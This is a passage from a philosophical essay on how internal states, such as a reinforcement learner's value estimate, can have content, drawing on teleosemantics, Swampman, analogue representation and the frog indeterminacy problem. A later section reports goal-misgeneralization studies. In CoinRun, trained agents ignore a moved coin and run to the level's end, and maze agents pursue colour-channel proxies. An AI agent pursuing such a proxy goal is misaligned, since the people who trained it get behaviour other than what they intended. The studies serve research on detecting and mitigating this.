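Harding stipulates a task, and the Sokoban agent's designers chose one. To cover animals, a theory of content needs standards that do not depend on anyone's choice. Many philosophers find these standards in *function*, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also thump, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so a heart that does not pump fails at its function. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that explain content through such functions. A thermometer differs from a rock in a similar way. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it.

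Dretske moved to a theory of this kind in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird has a visual state that occurs when a red pellet is in view, and at first this state has no particular effect on its behavior. The bird pecks at various things, the red pellets taste good, and learning connects the state to pecking. The connection forms partly because the state correlates with red pellets, since a state that occurred at random would not have led to food. Learning has given the state control over movement because of what it indicates, and for Dretske this gives it the function of indicating red pellets. If the state later occurs in front of a red button, it misrepresents the button.

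This gives Dretske an answer to the charge that the state is only a relay. The bird pecked just now because the visual state occurred, and what the state indicates adds nothing to that explanation. But to explain why that state causes pecking rather than preening, we have to mention red pellets. Ramsey accepted that learning can recruit a state for this reason, but denied that this makes it a representation. A gunsmith also uses a firing pin because it responds reliably to the trigger, and that does not make the pin a representation. Dretske can exclude the pin because the gunsmith's choice is not learning by the gun, but he then has to say why learning should matter so much. Daniel Dennett asked him why evolution or design could not also make a state a representation. Butlin mentions the simple reply that thermostats and flowers would then count as having thoughts, but finds it unsatisfying.

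On a strict reading, Dretske's account implies that V has no content of its own in the single-cue learner. One of the learner's states registers the light, and because juice follows the light, that state comes to produce approach more strongly. This state is the recruited indicator. V is the strength of its connection to approach, so V measures how far the recruitment has gone. The learner was designed to approach more readily when V is high, so learning did not recruit V itself.

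Theories based on natural selection can account for V better. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both hold that selection gives the mechanisms of an animal's mind their functions. No ancestor of the animal ever had a value of 0.6875 for this particular light, but Millikan's theory also covers new states. Selection gave the chameleon a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to its background. When the chameleon sits on a background no chameleon has met before, its new colour still has the function of matching that background. Similarly, a mechanism for setting value estimates could give each new estimate a function.

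Millikan and Neander disagree about what determines a state's content. For Millikan, the content is the condition that must hold for the mechanisms that *consume* the state, meaning those that act on it, to succeed in the normal way. Neander thinks the content depends on what the mechanism that *produces* the state has the function of responding to. If an animal had a value estimate like V, approach would succeed when juice is coming, while the update responds to juice that has already come, so one history of selection can leave more than one candidate for the state's object.

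The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of representation covers both learning and selection. He holds that representations are internal states with relations to the world, such as correlation, that a system can exploit. These states must also take part in internal processes that serve some function. An outcome counts as a function if the system produces it reliably in varied circumstances and a stabilising process, such as selection or learning from feedback, has kept it in place because of its effects. The last requirement excludes cases such as a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, since neither selection nor learning from feedback has kept the leak there.

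### A duplicate without a history

If functions come from a history of selection or learning, something without that history has no functions. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and destroys him as he stands nearby, while by chance the tree's molecules form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write articles. It has his dispositions, but neither selection nor learning produced them. Most teleosemantic theories imply that Swampman's states have no content at first.

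Many people find this hard to believe. Swampman avoids traffic as well as Davidson would have done, and an observer who credited it with the belief that a car was coming would predict its behaviour just as well. Content that depends on history therefore appears not to help explain what happens now. Similarly, if a memory fault writes 0.6875 into a new single-cue learner that has never had a reward, the new machine will approach the light exactly as the old one does, and its next error will be the same.

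Defenders of historical theories accept the result. Butlin, writing about agency, agrees that Swampman would not be an agent at first, and cites Millikan and Shea in support. The result is less damaging than it looks, since Swampman starts to learn at once and would soon have habits that persist because they worked. Likewise, after a few trials, rewards would have set almost all of V in the new machine.

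The objection is stronger against the claim that content explains each movement as it happens, since Davidson and his copy would move in the same way. It has less force if function is meant to supply a standard of correctness. Two coins can be physically identical even though one is a forgery, because they have different histories. It is similarly reasonable to ask how the value 0.6875 arose if we want to know whether it is *too low*, and not merely what it will cause. Harding's tests give a different result, because a duplicate of the Sokoban agent would respond to every intervention just as the original did and would pass once someone stipulated its task.

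### The machine's functions and its designer's

Training gives an artificial network a history, but people arrange that history by choosing the data or the reward and keeping the networks that perform well. Dretske claimed in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's book discusses networks that learn.

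Butlin compares two landmark machine learning systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by *supervised learning*. For each training picture, it assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories, and the training procedure then used the correct label to adjust its weights. DQN, a system from 2015 that plays Atari video games, learned by *reinforcement learning*. Its only feedback was changes in the score, which didn't identify the move that would have been right. Its moves also affected which screens it received next, so it had to learn that a move with no immediate reward could make later rewards available.

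Both systems meet Dretske's conditions. In AlexNet, some pattern of activation correlates with pictures of pandas, and training makes that pattern produce the label "panda" because of the correlation. Butlin concludes that supervised and reinforcement learning both give functions to parts of a system, since both keep the features that have the right effects and change the others. Only reinforcement learning also gives the whole system a goal, because it selects outputs for what they contribute to reward over a series of moves. On this view, a supervised network trained to copy every move of a reinforcement learner would behave identically but have no goals, which is a milder version of the Swampman case. A reinforcement learner keeps its goals after its training stops, since that training still explains what it does.

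Butlin applied the same test to the language models of 2022 and argued that those trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model whose ability to reason came mainly from this kind of training. Such models need to be reassessed by Butlin's test.

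The single-cue learner belongs with AlexNet, even though it learns from reward. Its error, r − V, compares V with a target, much as AlexNet's training compares its answer with the correct label. The dispenser also releases juice whatever the learner does, so approaching the light does not affect what happens next. If Butlin is right, learning can give V the function of approximating the rewards, but it does not give the learner the goal of obtaining juice. Making the juice depend on approach would not be enough to change this. The learner would then face a simple bandit problem, and Butlin holds that systems for such problems are generally not agents, because their choices do not alter the situation they face next.

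The examples so far do not show that the functions belong to the machine, but the way these states arose supports that view. The designers of AlexNet did not assign its panda pattern to pandas, and the designers of the Sokoban agent did not tell it to store the direction of a future push in the block of memory for each square. Training produced these arrangements, and researchers had to discover them afterwards. This counts against the objection that the panda pattern has a function only because people wanted pictures sorted, just as a thermometer's column does. Training can also produce something the designer did not intend. If training makes a unit labelled "expected reward" respond usefully to brightness, the history of training, rather than the label, explains the unit's connections.

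The case is weaker for V in the single-cue learner, because its designer wrote the rule that ties V to reward. But the designer did not choose the value 0.6875, and the rewards would have corrected any other starting value. The designer did decide that juice counts as 1 and its absence as 0. Natural selection did something similar for the bird by making some pellets taste good, and few people conclude that the bird's learned habits have no functions of their own. Designers, unlike natural selection, do have thoughts. For a critic who thinks this difference is decisive, the test case would be a learning rule that arose by accident and then adjusted its numbers to the rewards that followed.

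## How a quantity can be right or wrong about something

If learning or selection gives V the function of approximating something, V can fail to do so. But the usual examples of states that can be right or wrong are beliefs, which are true or false, whereas a number can be nearly right. Philosophers also disagree about whether a quantity by itself has enough structure to have content. Both issues are easier to discuss once we separate four meanings of "graded".

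### Four things that can come in degrees

Sometimes the vehicle varies by degree but its content does not. In a digital computer, about five volts at a point in a circuit often stands for the digit 1, and about zero volts for 0. The voltage can drift slightly and still stand for the same digit.

In other cases the content is about an amount. A digital thermometer that shows "29" represents the room's temperature, but it uses two digits, which don't get bigger as the room warms up.

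A state can also express a degree of confidence. Suppose a doctor ticks "probable" rather than "certain" beside the word "measles". The doctor's confidence comes in degrees, even though the patient either has measles or does not, and the box is either ticked or empty.

Being a representation might also be a matter of degree. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga imagines a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when a bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. The cell counts as a certain kind of representation on a loose definition but not on a stricter one. Someone could conclude, though Artiga does not, that the cell is partly a representation. Even so, it has only two states, and if they are about anything, they are about whether ultrasound is present.

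Each of these cases is graded in only one way, so none of the four implies another. If V is about the chance of juice, it combines at least two of them, because the number varies by degree and its content concerns an amount. Representing the chance of juice as 0.6875 is different from being 68.75% confident that juice is coming. A state with the content "the chance of juice is 0.6875" is wrong whenever the chance is 0.8, whereas a state with the content "juice is coming", held with a confidence of 0.6875, is neither simply right nor simply wrong when the juice arrives.

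V also does not indicate how good the evidence for it is, and the single-cue learner keeps no counts that would. A learner that counted 3 drops in 4 trials would calculate the same proportion as one that counted 3,000 in 4,000, but their counts would show that the second proportion is more reliable.

### Larger states for larger quantities

Analogue representation is, in the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's phrase, "representation of magnitudes, by magnitudes". Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, uses the number twenty-nine to show how this differs from digital representation. A digital computer stores the number in binary as 11101, which takes five separate voltages, four high and one low. An analogue computer can store it as twenty-nine volts in one place. Maley argues that the difference is not between continuous and divided into steps, as people often assume, because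 engineers built analogue computers with discontinuous parts.

Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* gives a more exact definition. When the represented quantity rises, the magnitude that represents it must rise or stay the same, and the magnitude can rise only if the represented quantity has risen. A representation's resolution is the smallest difference it can register. Suppose a thermometer's column moves only in steps of one centimetre, one for each degree from 0 to 100. It has only 101 heights for all the temperatures in that range, but it is still analogue because a taller column always stands for a higher temperature.

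Whether V has an analogue vehicle depends on the hardware. A neuron could carry V as an analogue firing rate, but a digital computer stores 0.6875 as the binary digits 0.1011, which are not analogue. Noise in a firing rate usually produces a nearby value, such as 0.68 or 0.70, whereas a fault that flips one binary digit could change V to 0.625 or, just as easily, to 0.1875.

Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, uses this difference to argue that the brain has analogue vehicles. People's ability to tell two lines apart depends on the ratio of their lengths, so they can distinguish 40 inches from 50 as easily as 4 from 5. The same pattern, known as Weber's law, holds for loudness, weight, duration and numbers above three. If a noisy firing rate represents length, people should confuse similar lengths more often than very different ones. Binary digits give no reason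 to expect this, since the code for 40 (101000) differs by one digit from the code for 32 but by four from the code for 39.

Beck accepts that this is not a proof, since someone could design digital noise to produce the same pattern. Now suppose the single-cue learner has two lights, with chances of juice of 0.8 and 0.6, keeps a separate V for each, and approaches the light with the higher V. After long training with equal numbers of trials for each light, it will choose the worse light about 27% of the time. If the worse light's chance is 0.2, this falls to about 6%. The learner confuses similar chances more often even if it stores every digit perfectly, because the noise is in the rewards. Beck's argument therefore needs the specific pattern of Weber's law, not just the fact that similar things are harder to tell apart.

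Weber's law also has rival explanations. *The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision* proposes that brains, including those of insects, store numbers as two-part symbols, much as scientists write 6.9 × 10⁻¹. Unlike V alone, such a symbol conveys both an amount and how precise it is.

Maley argues that maps, the usual main example of structural representation, are the same type of representation as thermometers, differing only in their number of dimensions. If so, it matters less that V is a single number with little structure, because the relevant structure is the order of all the values V could take. But Maley sets aside the question of what makes something a representation. Artiga's stricter definition requires a system to use the relations between its states, as a traveller uses the distances between dots on a map. The learner with two lights does this when it compares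 its two values. The learner with one light never compares one value of V with another, so the case for calling its V a structural representation is weaker.

### Accuracy as a distance

If V is an estimate of the chance of juice, its value of 0.6875 is 0.1125 too low. V can then be more or less wrong, and we need to know what the degree of error measures. If V is instead a record of past rewards, weighted as the learning rule weights them, the same value is exact, and V is right by definition unless the system malfunctions.

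An estimate is better judged by how close it is to the true value than by whether it matches exactly. V starts at 0 and moves halfway to each reward, so it is always a whole number divided by a power of two, and no such number equals 0.8, the chance of juice. If only an exact match counted as correct, V would be incorrect after every trial, however long the learner trained, and a V of 0.01 would be no worse than a V of 0.79. Measuring the distance from 0.8 makes it possible to describe learning as an improvement.

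But there are different ways to measure distance. An estimate that is 0.1125 too low falls short by 14% if the true chance is 0.8, and by 75% if the true chance is 0.15. The learner's own rule gives a reason to prefer one measure. Suppose we penalise V after each trial by the square of the prediction error, (r − V)². When the chance of juice is 0.8, the average penalty for a given V is:

0.8(1 − V)² + 0.2V² = 0.16 + (V − 0.8)²

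The 0.16 is unavoidable because nobody can predict each drop. The rest is the squared distance between V and 0.8. Each update moves V to reduce the penalty for the latest trial, and moves it further when the penalty changes more steeply with V. The squared distance is therefore a natural measure for this learner. Meteorologists score probability forecasts the same way, so the formula also works if V is a degree of confidence that juice will come.

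A different rule would call for a different measure of error. If a learner raised V by 0.01 after every drop and lowered it by 0.01 after every omission, V would climb towards 1 rather than settle near 0.8, because juice comes more often than not. None of this shows that V *ought* to be near 0.8, because that depends on V's function. But if its function is to approximate the rewards, the rule helps determine how far off it is.

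Beck's work suggests handling imprecision differently, by building it into the content. When someone sees seven strokes on a page without counting them, the content of their experience might be a set of possibilities ranging from five to nine strokes. The experience is accurate if any of these is correct. For 27 strokes, the set might run from 20 to 34. Lyons (2021) similarly argues in *Contents of the approximate number system* that the contents of our rough sense of number are "genuinely approximate". On this approach accuracy is all or nothing again, and V would be correct if its content were "between 0.6 and 0.8".

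Nothing obvious in the single-cue learner would fix such a range. Beck bases the range on how well a perceiver can tell magnitudes apart. The learner with two lights confuses similar chances, so its mistakes could set a range, but the single-cue learner never has to tell one chance from another. Unless we invent a range for it, it is more natural to describe V as a precise estimate that is off by 0.1125.

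### A number has no parts to recombine

Someone who can think that the cup is hot and the plate is clean can also think that the cup is clean and the plate is hot. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that thought requires this ability to recombine, and he called the requirement the *generality constraint*. V cannot meet it because no part of 0.6875 stands for the light or the juice, so there is nothing to rearrange. A critic might conclude that V has no content.

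Adding cues only slightly expands what a learner can represent. A learner with two lights can store 0.8 for the red light and 0.3 for the green one, or the other way round. But because it can only pair lights with numbers, it can't represent that the juice comes before the light, or that the red light causes the green one.

Beck would reply that the constraint is a guide to what kind of content a state has. The abstract objects we use to label things should have a structure similar to that of the things themselves. Fractions suit temperatures because there is always another temperature between any two, while whole numbers suit basketball players. Sentence-like contents, which philosophers call *conceptual*, suit thinkers who can recombine their thoughts freely. A state that varies along a scale, such as V, needs a different kind of content, and a number or a range would suit it better.

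In an earlier talk, *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, Beck (2011) argued from experimental evidence that some cognitive states, not only perceptual ones, violate the constraint. Weber's law shows how this could happen. An animal might easily tell 4 from 8 and 7 from 14 but have great difficulty telling 7 from 8. If it had concepts of seven and eight, it should be able to combine them to think that seven is less than eight.

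The evidence is open to other interpretations. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* argues that pigeons could have "numerical-ish" concepts of rough amounts, and that these could meet the constraint. Beck's later paper also quotes the psychologists Justin Halberda and Darko Odic, who hold that even a baby would in theory do better than chance at telling 10,001 dots from 10,000, given enough trials. If so, an animal that struggles with 7 and 8 may be able to compare them, but unreliably. Duhau raises a more general difficulty for a related argument by the philosopher Heck, and doubts that any plausible, nontrivial reading of the constraint would include conceptual states and exclude perceptual ones.

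This dispute does not affect V, which fails the constraint on any demanding reading. Perception suggests that a state can fail the constraint and still have content. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck recalls Evans's own remark that experience seems to represent much that a person does not yet have concepts for. A person can see the exact shade of a wall, and be wrong about it, without having a concept of that shade. However, Beck's principle cannot show that V is such a state, because fractions also suit the temperature of a stone, and that temperature is not about anything. We can use the principle to decide which content to assign once we have another reason to assign one.

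### Content as a position among other states

In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content depends on its position among the other states a network can be in. The activations of all the network's units at a given moment can be treated as a point in an *activation space*, with one dimension for each unit. A network trained to distinguish the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks will come to put most mine echoes in one region and most rock echoes in another, with typical examples near the middle of each. On this view, known as *state-space semantics*, two states are similar in content if they are close together. The view therefore allows graded activations to have content, because it bases content on the distances between them.

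Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this does not explain how states in different systems can have similar contents. Two networks may have different numbers of units, and a unit in one need not correspond to any unit in the other. To compare positions in the two spaces, we have to know that their dimensions match. If we match the dimensions by what they represent, we have assumed the content that the theory was supposed to explain.

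Defenders replied that we can compare distances instead of coordinates. We give both networks the same inputs, measure the distances between each network's responses, and check whether inputs that produce distant responses in one network also do so in the other. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell did this with networks trained to sort colours and found close agreement, even between networks with different numbers of hidden units and different ways of coding the input.

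Two variations on the single-cue learner show how far this reply succeeds. The first learner stores 1 − V instead of V and approaches more readily when its number is low. The distances between its states are the same as in the original, and its 0.3125 seems to have the same content as the original's 0.6875. The second learner's number follows puffs of air exactly as V follows drops of juice. Its distances are also the same, yet its number is presumably not about juice. Telling these learners apart requires looking at which events change their numbers, which is a matter of tracking and function. Fodor and Lepore are right that geometry alone is not enough, but distances can show that two codes are equivalent once something else has connected them to the world.

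It is also unclear which features of a network the theory should apply to. In *Pre-Determinant Cognition in Neural Networks*, Verhaegh (2009) says that Shea treats clusters of activation patterns, rather than single points, as the vehicles of content. Verhaegh is sympathetic but thinks that a network's weights may also have a kind of intentionality, because they guide the network towards claims about the world, though they are not claims themselves.

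### From graded activation to distinct states

A person reaching for a cup has either chosen the cup or not, although the activity of their neurons varies smoothly. *Dynamic field theory* is a mathematical account of how distinct states can arise from such activity. For a single unit with activation u, the basic equation is:

τ du/dt = −u + h + s + wσ(u)

The left side is the rate at which u changes, multiplied by a constant τ that sets the time scale. The resting level h is negative, and s is the input. The function σ(u) is close to 0 when u is below a threshold and close to 1 when u is above it, so w is the extra input an active unit gives itself.

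Suppose the unit has a sharp threshold at 0, h is −5 and w is 4. While the unit is off, u settles at s − 5, so the input s has to reach 5 to switch it on. Once it is on, u settles at s − 1, so it stays on until the input falls below 1. With an input of 3, u can settle at either −2 or 2, depending on whether the unit was already on. A smooth change in the input therefore produces a sudden switch, and small fluctuations do not reverse it.

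A field contains many such units arranged along a dimension, such as hue. Nearby units excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so activation above the threshold gathers into a peak. In *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, Tekülve and Schöner (2024) treat these stable patterns as intentional states. They simulated a robot that drives past coloured blocks, picks up paint and learns which colour results when it puts one paint on another. A peak at a hue stands for a perceived or desired colour, and a unit connected to three colours stands for a belief about which colour results from mixing.

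*Neural dynamic concepts for intentional systems* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2019) describes a similar agent that can respond to its mistakes. If a painted block does not turn the colour that an active belief predicted, a mismatch signal suppresses that belief, and the agent can assign another unit to the new combination. A mere absence of evidence for the belief does not suppress it.

In these models, a state is either present or absent, but its position along the dimension can vary. A peak can represent a slightly wrong shade of blue, so its accuracy can be measured as a distance from the correct shade. V has no comparable threshold. A change from 0.6875 to 0.6874 makes the learner slightly less ready to approach, and no value marks where one state ends and another begins.

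The robot shows that graded activity can produce stable, separate states that the system itself can reject, which answers the objection that graded activity is too fluid to carry content. It does not show that peaks are about anything in their own right, because its designers chose the dimensions, wired each field to particular sensors and motors, and organised the design using terms from philosophy such as "belief" and "desire".

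### Degrees of aboutness

Some philosophers who study simple organisms hold that intentionality lies on a continuum. On one version of this view, states are more strongly intentional the further ahead they reach. Near the low end, when glucose begins to run low, some wild strains of yeast start preparing to digest another sugar, galactose, up to 3.8 hours before the glucose is gone. Preparing takes resources, which are wasted if the dip in glucose turns out to be temporary, so the yeast's state can be wrong in a modest sense. At the other end are human beliefs and plans, which can concern events years away and need not lead to any action.

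This scale mostly measures how complex a content is. A plan for next year is more complex than a preparation for the next few hours, but it is not obviously *more about* something, just as a long letter is no more a letter than a short one. The theory also has sharp boundaries. It excludes pure reflexes and existing artificial agents that learn to anticipate, because nothing in them resembles an organism's need to keep its whole body going. An animal that updated V could therefore be on the scale, but a computer running the same rule would not be.

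If aboutness itself came in degrees, it would have borderline cases, as baldness does. We can count every hair on a man's head and still find no fact that settles whether he is bald. Likewise, we might know V's whole history and everything it does, and still find no fact that settles whether it represents the chance of juice. A hidden activation whose role nobody has worked out yet is different, because more research could give an answer.

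V is a reasonable candidate for a borderline case. The learner keeps it between trials, uses it, and corrects it, but cannot recombine it or use it to consider a situation the learner is not in. These features do not form a single scale, however. The Sokoban agent plans routes before taking them, whereas the yeast does not compare routes. But only the yeast has a body to maintain, so neither clearly ranks above the other.

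Supporters of the continuum often appeal to evolution, since minds developed gradually from simpler systems. This gradual development makes borderline cases likely but does not prove they exist, because gradual changes can have sudden effects. For example, a smoothly rising input can suddenly switch on a unit in a dynamic field.

If V is a borderline case, there would be no definite answer to whether the gap between 0.6875 and 0.8 is an error or merely a difference between two numbers. The gap would still be 0.1125, and it does not follow that V is only half wrong.

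## Which thing the state is about

V is 0.1125 too low only if it is about the chance of juice. It is exact if it is a record of past rewards, and certain to be wrong if it is a forecast of the next drop, which will be 1 or 0. So even if V has a function, and therefore some content, we still don't know what it is about. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem using a simpler case, a frog catching flies.

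### A frog that snaps at specks

A frog flicks out its tongue when it sees something small and dark move. In the late 1950s physiologists found cells in the frog's eye that respond to such things, and people came to call them "fly detectors". A passing air-gun pellet could also set them off. Here are four things the frog's state might represent, and whether the state would be accurate under each when the frog snaps.

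| Possible content | At an edible beetle | At a pellet | At a moving spot of shade that an experimenter casts on the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly is there | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Food is there | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Something small, dark and moving is there | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The retina has a certain pattern on it | Right | Right | Right |

The *indeterminacy problem* is that the history of selection does not obviously favour any row. The same ancestors caught flies, got fed, and responded to moving specks, all by way of patterns on the retina.

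The retinal pattern raises a separate difficulty because it is a step between the speck and the state, not a rival description of the speck. Fred Dretske illustrated this in 1986 with ocean bacteria that die in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads down to oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The internal magnets have either misrepresented where the safe water is or correctly represented the local magnetic field.

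Dretske replied that a state is about the distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, since no fixed list of nearer signals then includes every way. But *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this seems to imply that inborn senses cannot misrepresent anything. Dretske later appears to have dropped the condition as a general requirement. The single-cue learner would fail the condition anyway, because it has only one way to detect juice.

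### What the tongue needs and what the eye detects

The frog's visual system produces the state, and the mechanism that launches the tongue consumes it. On Millikan's theory, the content is whatever had to be true of the world for the tongue mechanism to succeed in the usual way on the occasions when it helped the frog's ancestors survive. There had to be food in front of the frog, so the content is that frog food is there. This answer also places the state's object in the world, because a retinal image can't nourish a frog.

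The frog's success also depended on things such as oxygen and gravity, and its state is presumably not about those. Defenders answer that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is present whether or not the frog's cells fire. Karen Neander raised a harder version of the objection, which is that snapping at a fly helped the frog only when the fly carried no infection and no crow was nearby, so the content might have to include those conditions too. Millikan replied that the visual system would need some sensitivity to infections and crows before its signals could be about them. This is plausible, but it makes the content depend partly on what the system producing the signal can detect.

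For Neander, what a state represents depends mainly on what its producer detects. Selection can favour only dispositions that ancestors had. The frog's visual system never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. It did respond to small, dark, moving things, so Neander takes its state to represent them. To exclude the retinal pattern, she adds that the system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round. On this account, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual mistake, but a frog with a damaged thalamus does make one when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

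The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that separates the two answers more sharply. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an inner state caused by red things. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads because the climb keeps its carriers away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf nearby, even though a living kimu may never have seen a snorf and could not recognise one. On Neander's theory, it means that something is red.

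Millikan accepts the result. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends it on the ground that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Neander replies to such arguments that the science of vision needs contents of her kind, because it explains how animals represent the surfaces of things first and their deeper properties only afterwards. Functions can settle what the state is about, since each theory uses them to give it a definite object, but it is difficult to choose between the two theories.

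### The two answers applied to V

Suppose an animal used the single-cue learner's rule and its ancestors got more juice by being near the light when the juice arrived. Approaching the light succeeds when juice is on the way, so on Millikan's account the state is about the coming juice.

Millikan's account also gives a reason to take V to be about the chance of juice rather than the next drop. Millikan holds that a signal belongs to a set, and that a systematic rule pairs the members of the set with conditions in the world. For example, when a honey bee returns from a source of nectar, it performs a dance in which one stretch is longer the farther away the nectar is. V can take many values between 0 and 1, but the next drop either comes or does not, so such a rule could pair values of V with chances of juice but not with single outcomes.

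The approach mechanism, however, works without exact chances, because the learner with two lights approaches the one with the higher value. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.6, the learner would choose just as well with their squares, 0.64 and 0.36. The update does depend on the scale of V, because it subtracts V from the reward and would push 0.64 back up towards 0.8. If the update counts as a consumer of V, then V represents an amount on the scale of reward. If only approach counts, V may represent only that one light is a better prospect than another.

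The light could also be part of the content. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. On Millikan's account, the time and place of the splash are part of the signal, which means that there is danger here and now. The learner likewise uses V when the light comes on, so the light could specify the time and place, and V the amount. In that case, "V is about the cue" and "V is about future reward" are compatible, since each picks out part of a single content, that juice is this likely here and now.

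Neander offers her theory only for sensory and perceptual states, so applying it to V extends it. A future drop cannot have caused V, so her theory suggests that V is about past rewards. But her rule about means and ends would allow V to be about the dispenser's setting instead. The setting causes the drops, and an animal that moved between rich and poor feeding places would benefit from responding to drops as a means of responding to how rich the place is.

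The two theories now nearly agree, because the setting that produced the past drops will normally produce the next one too. Suppose, though, that someone turns the dispenser down from 0.8 to 0.2 just after the fourth trial, which changes nothing inside the learner. V is now 0.4875 too high if it has to fit the next approach, but still 0.1125 too low if it only has to reflect the setting that produced the drops so far.

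### The coin and the wall

Pietroski proposed a test for the kimu: plant a red flag among the snorf and see whether the kimu join them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of the same form on artificial agents, though for a different purpose. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

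The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The agents could still collect coins by accident, because a coin often lies in the way. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent left the coin behind and kept jumping up and down indefinitely.

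These agents also estimate value, because their training method pairs a *critic*, which estimates V(s), with an *actor*, which chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In another test, they let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic seems to have learned to respond to the wall, while the actor seems to have learned simply to move right.

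This is strong evidence about what the states respond to, but it settles what they are about only if we add a theory. On Neander's approach, training could not favour the critic for a sensitivity to coins that it never had, so a high estimate represents the end of the level and is correct even when no coin is there. On Millikan's approach, we ask why high estimates at the wall went with success. They did so because the coin produced the reward, and the wall alone would have produced none, so a high estimate at a wall with no coin is a mistake about the reward to come.

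Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of a level produced agents that would collect a coin anywhere. Neander's approach suggests that this training gave the agent's states a new object, while Millikan's suggests that it made them better at representing the object they already had.

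*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for whether an agent intends an outcome. Roughly, the agent intends the outcome if it would act differently were the outcome guaranteed anyway. An agent from the standard training would still run to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent that had seen coins in many positions would stop running to the end if the coin lay in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. But the test compares only the outcomes that somebody thinks of. Langosco and colleagues admit that other goals might explain their agents' behaviour, and they needed the permeable wall to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall".

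Incompetence could also explain low scores in changed levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for this by also scoring its agents on a substitute goal not used in training. Where the two goals required different behavior, the agents that did badly on the true goal did well on the substitute, which implies that they were still pursuing something.

### When the list of candidates is wrong

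In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a different explanation. A computer image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. When offered a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line, but others whose training differed only in its random starting point chose the gem.

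Ramanauskas and Şimşek then had agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents' choices predicted much of how they would choose between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Apparent interest in shape was therefore often interest in a colour channel. The relationship was weaker than the researchers expected, and no simple rule explained how a few of the agents behaved.

This matters for the indeterminacy problem because "yellow thing" and "line" were the obvious candidates, and for many agents neither was right. The same may be true of "fly", "food" and "speck" for the frog. These are our words, and the frog's cells may sort things in a way that no short English phrase matches. A state can have a definite object that is hard to name, so our failure to choose among familiar descriptions is weak evidence that there is no object.

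In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly coherent, in that one score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs the researchers had held back. Shape generally mattered more than colour in these agents, unlike in the yellow-line experiment.

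The agents also stayed partly attracted to features of the first target after the second stage of training, even when the second target lacked those features. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second, which resembles blocking in rats. If training fixes what a state is about, two stages of training can support different answers for the same agent. The second stage explains why the agent now seeks black rings, but only the first explains why it still heads for red crosses.

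### Keeping hold of one thing

The philosopher Tyler Burge rejects accounts of representation based on tracking and function. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he denies that representation can be reduced to reliable causes, information or covariation that serves a biological purpose. In *Origins of Perception*, Burge contrasts perception, which has conditions of accuracy, with the mere registration of information. The mark of perception is *perceptual constancy*. As a friend walks away, the image on your retina shrinks, but your friend does not appear to shrink, because your visual system continues to represent your friend as the same size.

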